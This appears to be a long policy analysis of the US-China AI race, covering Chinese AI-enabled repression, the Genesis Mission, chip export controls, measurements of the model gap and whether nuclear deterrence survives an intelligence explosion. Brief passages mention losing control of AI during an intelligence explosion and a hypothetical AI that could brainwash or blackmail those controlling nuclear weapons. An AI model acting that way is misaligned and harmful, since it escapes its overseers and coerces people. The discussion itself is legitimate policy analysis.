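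People who still wanted to develop AI as fast as possible replied that China wouldn't slow down too. A blunt version of this reply is the headline of an UnHerd article by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether the reply is right depends on whether each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning and whether either could check what the other was doing.

### What the Chinese state does with AI

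Amodei and Anthropic both cite Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, as their main evidence of what the CCP would do with better AI. Anthropic says security agencies there combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from restrictions on them, but investigators who are more independent have found much the same.

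In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by police in Xinjiang and published its findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app fed a central system that collected data on people and flagged some of them for legal behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Officials then received instructions through the app to investigate them. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

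AI also appears to help the state keep control elsewhere in China. In a 2023 paper, *AI-tocracy*, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. In related work on trade, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial recognition from China, and more so in years when they had unrest.

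Chinese law requires censorship of generative AI. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering it to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. This helps explain why the Chinese models Colin Kahl described avoid questions about Tiananmen Square.

Advocates add that repression today still needs many people. Officials in Xinjiang had to question the people the system flagged. Police officers and soldiers also sometimes refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic police force that obeys one leader perfectly, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. Unlike past dictatorships, one with these tools might never end. This is speculation, though it follows fairly naturally from what the state already does.

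All of this shows much more about how the CCP treats people in China than about what it would do to everyone else. Anthropic points to China's hacking and its army's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but the American armed forces also hack their adversaries and build drone swarms. China's threats to take Taiwan by force are better evidence, because they show it is willing to coerce people outside its control. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so the threats don't necessarily mean it wants to rule countries it doesn't claim.

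Aschenbrenner concedes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He argues that the world shouldn't have to find out, because it couldn't undo the mistake of trusting the CCP. That is a fair reason to keep decisive power away from the CCP, and from most governments.

### For America's sake, or for everyone's

Some advocates want America to win because winning would be good for America. J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy, another hawkish Washington think tank, makes this argument in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He warns that Chinese dominance would end "American dominance and sovereignty", and says that America can "afford no peer competitor in AI". He pictures Chinese drones taking off from a caravan park in Missouri to destroy American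 bombers, and concludes that America no longer has time for preventive restraints and licensing.

A Chinese official could accept the same argument with the countries' names swapped. That doesn't refute it, because governments do have special duties to their own citizens. But the argument gives a Brazilian or an Indian no reason to hope that America wins, and it gives the Chinese official a good reason to race.

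The moral version of the argument is that an American or Western victory would be better for the world, including people in China. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what their government does. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can find and correct their mistakes. On that view, the worst outcome is for anyone to commit humanity permanently to one plan, which an American government could also do.

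For this reason, the moral version of the argument also limits what the winner may do with AI. Amodei's list of those who might misuse powerful AI to seize power starts with the CCP, followed by democracies, and also includes AI companies, including his own. He would let democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would "make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

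If China became a liberal democracy, Amodei's reason for keeping it behind would mostly disappear, since he says he singles it out for combining AI skill with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Waller's reason would still apply, because a democratic China could be a peer competitor too.

### If only some of the premises hold

If very powerful AI is decades away, there is little reason to hurry, because America would have to keep its current lead for decades before that lead became decisive.

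If the CCP would use a decisive advantage no worse than Washington would, the moral argument for American dominance fails. The self-interested argument holds even then, because most Americans would still prefer their own government to have the power.

If China isn't racing to build superintelligence, America can be first without sacrificing caution. It would still want to protect its AI companies from theft, because a stolen model could suddenly put China in the race. It would also want to avoid persuading Beijing to start racing.

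If China would match Western restraint, and each side could verify the other's restraint, an agreement would be better than a race even if every other premise were true. Neither side would have to risk the other winning, and both would have more time to work on safety.

Even if all five premises hold, America still has to be able to win by a large enough margin. Aschenbrenner says that a win by a couple of months would probably be "a pyrrhic victory", after a race that left no time for caution and brought the world to the brink of destroying itself. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which is closer to the narrow margin he feared than to the wider one he wanted. Someone who accepts the whole argument could therefore think that tightening chip controls matters more than training the next model faster.

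The conclusion changes most if the advantage from being first is large but not decisive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping a year of safety tests would raise America's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, but would also raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. Skipping the tests would be worth it only if losing were more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Losing might well be that bad if the winner could permanently subjugate everyone else, but it would not be if the winner had only a bigger AI industry and somewhat better weapons, which its rivals could copy or defend against.

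A weaker advantage would still be a reason to stay competitive. A paper from OpenAI on international security notes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. America could keep that kind of strength without racing or requiring AI companies to skip safety tests. For instance, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that countries secure domestic supplies of AI chips and drones, because a country that depends on Taiwan for chips would be in serious trouble if a conflict cut off its supply.

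## Pooling company, scientific and government resources

People who want America to stay ahead of China disagree about how near superintelligence is, but most want companies, scientists and government to work on AI together. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) calls for "a unified front" that combines public and private investment, restricts technology sales to China and gets AI into government offices quickly. Williams, who wrote it as a fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thinks America needs this front because Xi Jinping is already mobilizing Chinese society at every level.

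China's record gives mixed support for pooling. He points out that Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, has set up two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology, and that local governments supplied two-thirds of China's funding for science and technology in 2022. But he also describes how billions of dollars from the state's first chip fund went to failed projects, including a plant in Wuhan that never made a chip. And DeepSeek, the company that alarmed Washington in January 2025, got its money from its founder's hedge fund, not from the state.

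### From a new Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission

The boldest American proposal is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked for the defence secretary to give items the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. A manufacturer of electrical transformers, for instance, might have to supply an AI data centre before a hospital.

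The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named no sum for the programme, and Congress has not created it. A year later, the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) put a narrower request first, for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

The Trump administration chose a looser kind of cooperation. In July 2025 it published "Winning the Race", the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, names the authors as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. In 23 pages they list more than 90 actions under three "pillars":

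- **Innovation.** Agencies remove rules that slow AI down, encourage companies to release open models that anyone can download, and use more AI themselves.
- **Infrastructure.** The government speeds up permits for data centres and the power supply they need.
- **Diplomacy and security.** The Commerce and State departments help industry sell American AI to friendly countries, while the government tightens controls on what rivals can buy.

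The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* points out that the goals are nonbinding. But Trump immediately acted on some of them. According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, he told agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models, speed up data-centre permits and promote AI exports. Under these orders, the government buys from companies and helps them get permits and sell abroad, but it doesn't build anything itself.

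The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is closer to a joint project. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as uniting people, computers and data in "one cooperative system for research". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the Energy Department in charge because it runs the national laboratories. The department must build a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents would then propose hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories.

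The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The secretary had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

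Trump's order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", but unlike the commission's proposed programme, the mission doesn't aim to build AGI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science. The order provides no money, so everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates.

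### Who brings what

Companies bring most of the money. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), compares this with the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years. After the four American companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned spending at about $725 billion.

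The American government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s, which is very roughly $35 billion today. The $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in one year is about twenty times as much, though some of it goes on things other than AI. Their planned spending is also larger as a share of America's economy, even though the economy has grown greatly since 1945. It is more than 2% of a single year's output, while the bomb cost a little under 1% of one wartime year's output, spread over several years.

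Whoever pays for a data centre usually decides what it is for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, could choose which plants to build because the Army paid for them. No official had that power over AI in 2026. Company executives decided how many data centres to build, which models to train and, mostly, when to release them. Even the White House accord on safety controls that six companies signed in September was voluntary. The government does have more influence than the spending figures suggest, because it can block a company's chip sales abroad without spending anything.

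Companies also employ most of the people who build frontier models. Universities and national laboratories have long supplied the research behind these models. But Chan says companies now share less of their best work with academics, and university researchers can't get nearly as much compute as companies can. He wants a federal programme to give them compute for research that may take years to produce results.

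The laboratories also have data that companies want. According to Trump's order, the federal government holds the largest collection of scientific datasets in the world. Pooling this data with company technology raises the question of who owns a discovery that a company's AI makes with public data on a public supercomputer. The order leaves the energy secretary to write the rules on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Rules that favor the companies would give away a public asset, but strict rules might lead companies to keep their best models out of the project.

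Government is most useful where companies can't buy what they need. Electricity is the clearest case, because a company can order its own gas turbines but can't give itself planning permission or a connection to the grid. Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9% of the country's demand and more than twice what they used in 2024. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80% of that was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but China is still building much faster than America.

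The government also decides which foreign researchers may work in America. Williams cites data showing that the country attracts more AI talent than it loses and relies heavily on researchers from China. A policy for staying ahead of China therefore depends partly on Chinese scientists, whom security officials may be most reluctant to give access to frontier models. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology workers use, making foreign staff more expensive for companies.

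American AI companies and the government have begun to work together more closely on security. The companies accuse Chinese rivals of *distillation*, which here means using thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and then training a cheaper model on them. Anthropic reports that the White House science office has issued a memo on the practice and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. The companies can spot the fake accounts, but they want the law to state that the practice is illegal and to make it easier for them to share their findings with one another.

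### Withhold the chips or sell them

The Action Plan's third pillar aims to sell American AI abroad and to keep it from China, and these aims can conflict. Advocates of dominance disagree about which should come first, and the Trump administration has changed its position more than once.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the Biden administration's controls. In July it said it would allow them again. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, a far more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%. Taking a share of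 the money does not reduce any danger these chips pose to American security.

The rules followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider each application to export the H200 and similar chips on its merits. NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026) listed the conditions: Nvidia had to keep America well supplied, a third party had to inspect the chips, the Chinese armed forces couldn't use them, and China could buy no more than half as many as American customers did.

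Very few chips have gone to China under these rules. On 24 February an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The next day Nvidia said it had a licence for a small number, but it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, and nobody knew whether Beijing would let the chips in, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By July shipments had begun, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called them "minimal" in testimony that Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China* quotes.

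Anthropic is among the firmest supporters of withholding chips from China. It cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027, so China can't easily replace what America refuses to sell. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed taking the decision away from Trump. TechCrunch's *Department of Commerce may approve Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* describes their bill, which would make the Commerce Department refuse every licence to export advanced AI chips to China for 30 months.

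The other camp thinks export controls make America lose customers. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* criticizes a Biden rule from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and put many allies in the second, where the number of chips they could have was strictly limited. Several governments took offence and began looking for alternatives to American technology, which gave China an opportunity. Trump dropped the rule in May 2025. Some in this camp would also sell to China itself. They reason that every Nvidia chip sold there is a sale Huawei loses, and that these sales keep Chinese programmers writing software that runs best on American hardware.

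Much depends on whether controls speed up China's own chip industry, as Chan thinks they do. Chinese companies had about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Anthropic and Williams both reply that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, so the controls can't fully explain this shift. The market shares are also compatible with the Huawei figures, because a company can take much of the Chinese market while making few chips by world standards. Controls have probably made Chinese chipmakers more determined and better supported, but not yet a match for Nvidia.

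The hope of keeping China dependent on American chips looks weaker. In September 2025 China's internet regulator forbade local companies to buy Nvidia chips, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Gains Path to Ship Older H200 AI Chips to China*. Beijing isn't going to let itself become dependent on chips it turns away. If it later admitted them in large numbers, it could still keep supporting Huawei, and the American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. Anthropic warns that they might even free Huawei to export more of its own chips.

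This is a good argument against selling to China, but not against selling to Brazil or Japan. Even there, selling widely interferes with denying China compute. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on banned American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because American law restricts selling chips but not renting them over the internet. Chips also reach China through smuggling. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. A government that wants to sell widely and still deny China compute has to know who is using each chip, as well as who bought it.

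Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the drawbacks of controls grow the longer AI takes to affect national power, because China has more time to build its own supply chain. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, can reasonably accept that controls will make Huawei stronger in the 2030s. Ding thinks the effects may take ten years or more, and on that timescale a stronger Huawei looks like much too great a drawback. Chan takes a middle position and would keep the controls on the most advanced chips and chip-making tools, but put most of the effort into energy, open models and research at home.

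### Anthropic and its critic

In its paper, Anthropic also argues that a close race would push American companies to release models without proper testing and make governments afraid to regulate, so a secure lead and safety support each other. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed advocacy group Build American AI, replied in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* that Anthropic is using China to justify a "regulatory thicket" that only Anthropic could navigate.

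Leamer partly misdescribes the paper. Anthropic doesn't ask for domestic safety rules in it. It asks the government to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. Leamer accepts the first two as useful tools, and the third is close to what he wants himself. He also infers that Anthropic wants to restrict open models generally, although it warns only about Chinese ones in the paper. But he is right about the company's wider programme. Anthropic has lobbied for testing and reporting rules, and it publishes a separate framework on how governments should deal with catastrophic risks from AI.

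Neither Leamer nor Anthropic shows how safety rules affect America's lead. Leamer doesn't name a rule that has delayed an American model. Anthropic cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The American models were clearly safer, but American companies had achieved this with very little regulation. The test also doesn't show that customers will pay for safer models, though a bank or a hospital might.

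Leamer is more persuasive about price. He shares Drexel's fear that cheap Chinese models will drive out slightly better American ones. Chan's testimony supports him, since Airbnb's customer-service agent already relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's open model. American companies have less reason to give good models away, because they earn more by charging for them. Chan suggests that the government might pay them to release good models free. That would be a real case of pooling, because public money would buy something that helps the country compete but isn't in the companies' commercial interest.

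Ding doubts that Americans can export a purely American product. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, so a single sale abroad can count as an export for both countries.

### How well the Manhattan Project fits

The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for pooling company, scientific and government resources than critics sometimes allow. The Army directed the project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

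But the project made a secret weapon for a single buyer, while AI companies sell their products all over the world. They pay for their data centres with money from those sales and from investors who hope for many more. If the US government took frontier AI into a secret programme, the companies would lose most of their customers, and Congress would have to replace the money, at $725 billion a year, nearly as much as the Pentagon spends. The government would also have to decide who controlled the result.

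Secrecy would also be harder than it was for the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos even though the Army guarded it closely, but the project did not have to give customers access to its work. American AI companies sell access to their models, so Chinese companies can distil them without a spy. The American companies can still keep their methods and the models' weights secret.

The commission's two requests, long contracts and priority orders, could help companies build faster while they went on selling to the public. Neither requires secrecy or a state monopoly. The government would mostly be a large customer with the right to have its orders filled first, although calling this a Manhattan Project suggests that it would be in command.

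Chan applies the same comparison to China's effort to build a chip industry that doesn't need foreign suppliers, and it fits rather well. The state has one clear goal and is prepared to pay for it, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-making machine, which America and its allies refuse to sell to China. The prototype is probably still years from commercial use.

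## Whether being first gives a decisive and lasting advantage

In 2026, estimates of America's lead over China in AI models ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months. An eight-month lead with today's models wouldn't let one country dictate to another, but people who expect a decisive advantage think the lead would grow. They expect AI systems to take over most AI research, and each improvement to make the systems better researchers, leading to an intelligence explosion. In their view, the country that entered it a few months early would soon be years ahead in capability, and would then build weapons or defences that neutralise its rival's nuclear deterrent.

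A lead can be valuable even if one of these steps fails, but on this account the leader can impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival only if all four happen.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the figure was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

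Outside evidence is thinner and less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging which research is worth doing or whether it has worked.

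If that remains true, it limits how fast research can go. If people do a fifth of the work and can't speed up, research would go only five times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over nearly all of the work, including the judgment.

American companies' use of AI to develop their next models may already be widening the gap with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. It cites large gains by two American models announced in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But spending more on compute can also produce large gains, so these gains don't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

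### What a four-month lead is worth

One common measure of an AI model is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 both Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a country with a four-month lead has models that can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can, such as two weeks of work instead of one.

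If AI research speeds up until task length doubles every month, the same four-month lead contains four doublings, so the leader's model can do tasks 16 times as long as the rival's. When the rival's model can do a week's work, the leader's can do nearly four months' work. The factor is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time, so it can grow enormously as the doubling time shrinks, even if the lead in months stays the same.

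The leader's advantage can also shrink again. If progress later slows to one doubling every four months, the follower reaches the same slowdown four months later, and the advantage falls back to a factor of 2. The advantage would then have been large only briefly. To make it last, the leader would have to do something in that time that the rival couldn't undo by catching up.

A longer lead can partly substitute for acceleration. Even at today's rate, the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would amount to a factor of 8 to 64, while the "several months" that it thought America had in May 2026 would amount to little more than 2. Advocates and critics therefore disagree chiefly about acceleration. A lead of weeks can reasonably matter to someone who expects monthly doublings, but it has little importance if today's rate continues.

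Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite one reason to expect a smaller advantage from being first. Extra compute and data seem to improve models by smaller and smaller amounts, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They also give the best counterargument, which is that AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, and those gains may not depend on more compute and data. Nobody knows whether such discoveries would also become harder to make.

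Power doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks an AI can complete. A 16-fold lead in task length might make no difference to a war, or it might let one side design a weapon that the other couldn't design at all.

### How far ahead is far enough

Advocates of racing often seem to assume that at some level of capability, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the owner may need a far bigger lead. On a scale where today's best models are at level 1, a country with level 30 AI might overwhelm one at level 15 but have great difficulty with one at level 29, whose AI could design nearly as good a defence.

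This objection applies to Aschenbrenner's own example, the Gulf War. The coalition won with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, so its victory is very weak evidence of what a lead of a few months can do.

Advocates can reply that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader through 15 levels before its rival had passed one or two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that an explosion would make losing control more likely. That is a good reason not to want an explosion, but it doesn't show that the gap between the two countries would be small, so the advocates' reply would succeed if the leader kept control.

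The follower can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only level 5 protects a company against a state that makes the theft a top priority. They put the leading AI companies at level 2 or 3, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to level 4 or 5. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

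A stolen model is less useful to a thief with few chips, because running millions of copies takes a lot of compute. It also goes out of date. At one doubling a month, the leader's newest model would be 16 times ahead of the stolen one after four months, unless the thief could use the stolen model to start its own intelligence explosion.

Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model, does not require breaking into the leader's systems, but it only works on models the follower can query. In an intelligence explosion, a leading company might use its best models internally and release nothing close to them. Distillation would then be of little use, and theft would matter much more. A rival that could neither distil nor steal the leader's models might try to sabotage its data centres.

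### How far behind China is

Several organizations have measured the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models itself and keeps some of its tests private. AISI has compared two Chinese models with closed ones on cyber skills, and Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. The newest comparison, also on cyber skills, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

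| Published in 2026 | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI: best open-weight model against closed models, many subjects | 4 months |
| May | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five subjects | about 8 months |
| July | AISI, quoted by Clark: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI: GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

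Epoch's four-month estimate is generous to the followers because it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The figure compares open models with closed ones, not strictly China with America, although the highest-scoring open model in the data, Kimi K2.6, was Chinese.

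The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It scored 90% on a well-known public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It also says that private tests can overstate it, because testers may run the Chinese models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

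CAISI also estimates how much better the American models are, using a method like scoring an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. That gap means GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task where V4 Pro would succeed half the time.

Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best evidence that the gap is smaller. It did well in coding tests and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, in a broader text ranking, while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

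But K3 was much weaker at exploiting flaws in software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This would make sense if American models refuse dangerous cyber requests, because a model trained on their answers wouldn't learn those skills from them. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber skills came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Together, the measurements make four to eight months a reasonable estimate of the gap for most purposes, though it is smaller in some kinds of coding.

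AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's four-month lag was slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. These figures show no clear trend, so there is no sign yet that an intelligence explosion is widening America's lead over China. However, they cover only released models, so they could miss the start of one.

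None of these figures measures national power. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) look for AI's effects in a country's ability to deter and use force, the resources behind its power, and how well it understands and adapts to events. Benchmark scores don't directly measure any of these. Suppose two countries had identical models, but one had enough chips to run ten million copies and the other enough for one million. Their benchmark scores would be the same, but the first country would have ten times as many automated researchers. America's large lead in compute could therefore matter more than its small lead in models.

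### From invention to power

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI, argued in a 2023 paper that technologies with many uses change armed forces broadly but slowly. Their main example is electricity, which strengthened armed forces through communications, lighting and more productive factories rather than through any single weapon. It did most for countries with a strong electrical industry. Electric motors took roughly forty years after the first power stations to drive half of American factory machinery, because owners had to redesign their factories before electricity helped them much. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most from it, whoever invents it.

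Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the argument to weapons. If military strength depends on having large numbers of drones, a country with brilliant drone designs still has to manufacture them, and progress in robotics has been slow. China installs far more industrial robots than America does, so it could build many more weapons even with slightly worse AI.

Unlike electricity, AGI could redesign a factory itself. It could also supply much of the labour to build one, and it could improve its own software without building anything. The forty years that electricity took are therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take. Some delays would remain, because concrete takes time to set and someone still has to mine the metals.

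The political scientist James Fearon focuses more on human delays in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if AGI invented a superb way to use swarms of drones, he writes, officers, officials and manufacturers would still have to make thousands of small decisions about it. They would want different things and keep some of what they knew to themselves, and better computation can't remove those conflicts. A government could avoid some of them by letting AI make the decisions, but it would then have to trust the AI with its armed forces.

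### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lacks AGI. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's armed forces, so even a weak country can threaten a strong one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares conflict in the past to wrestling, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country fighting for its survival may bid higher than a stronger country with less at stake.

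AGI could change this by making possible a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons, or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. Fearon doubts both. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand.

An invented example shows how hard it would be to destroy a country's entire nuclear arsenal. Suppose the country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker would destroy all 300 only about one time in twenty. Even if the chance were 99.9% for each weapon, at least one would survive about one time in four, and one could be enough to destroy a city.

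Fearon mostly considers the strike and the defence separately, but an attacker would use both. In the same example, a 99% effective strike followed by a defence that stopped nine-tenths of the surviving weapons would be as good as a 99.9% effective strike, which is a real improvement, though attacking would still be a terrible gamble.

The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. It could cut its command systems off from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of American submarine hunters. If missile defences became perfect, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, shows that states already look for ways around defences. Many of these measures don't need AGI, so a country that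 had lost the race could still use them.

Fearon's argument is weakest where it assumes that states can adapt as threats appear, because adapting takes time. An intelligence explosion that did decades of weapons research in a year or two might not leave enough time, unless the rival had prepared early. His only answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons is that nuclear deterrence might then be among the smaller problems. He thinks it pointless to plan against an AI that can do anything physics allows.

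*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes the possibility of a "wonder weapon" more seriously. It quotes a comparison of a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox weakened the Aztecs. The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain, whereas China has nuclear weapons that can reach the United States.

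A commentary by LawAI, a research institute, points out that if Fearon is right, the winner of the race would not "rule the world". But the loser could still suffer badly. Fearon accepts that the first side to have better AI for finding targets might be able to take disputed territory, and he gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, counts China as near-totally disempowered if it merely stopped being a great power. Nuclear weapons might keep China's leaders safe at home without preventing that loss of status, much as North Korea is secure but in a position few governments would want.

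### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

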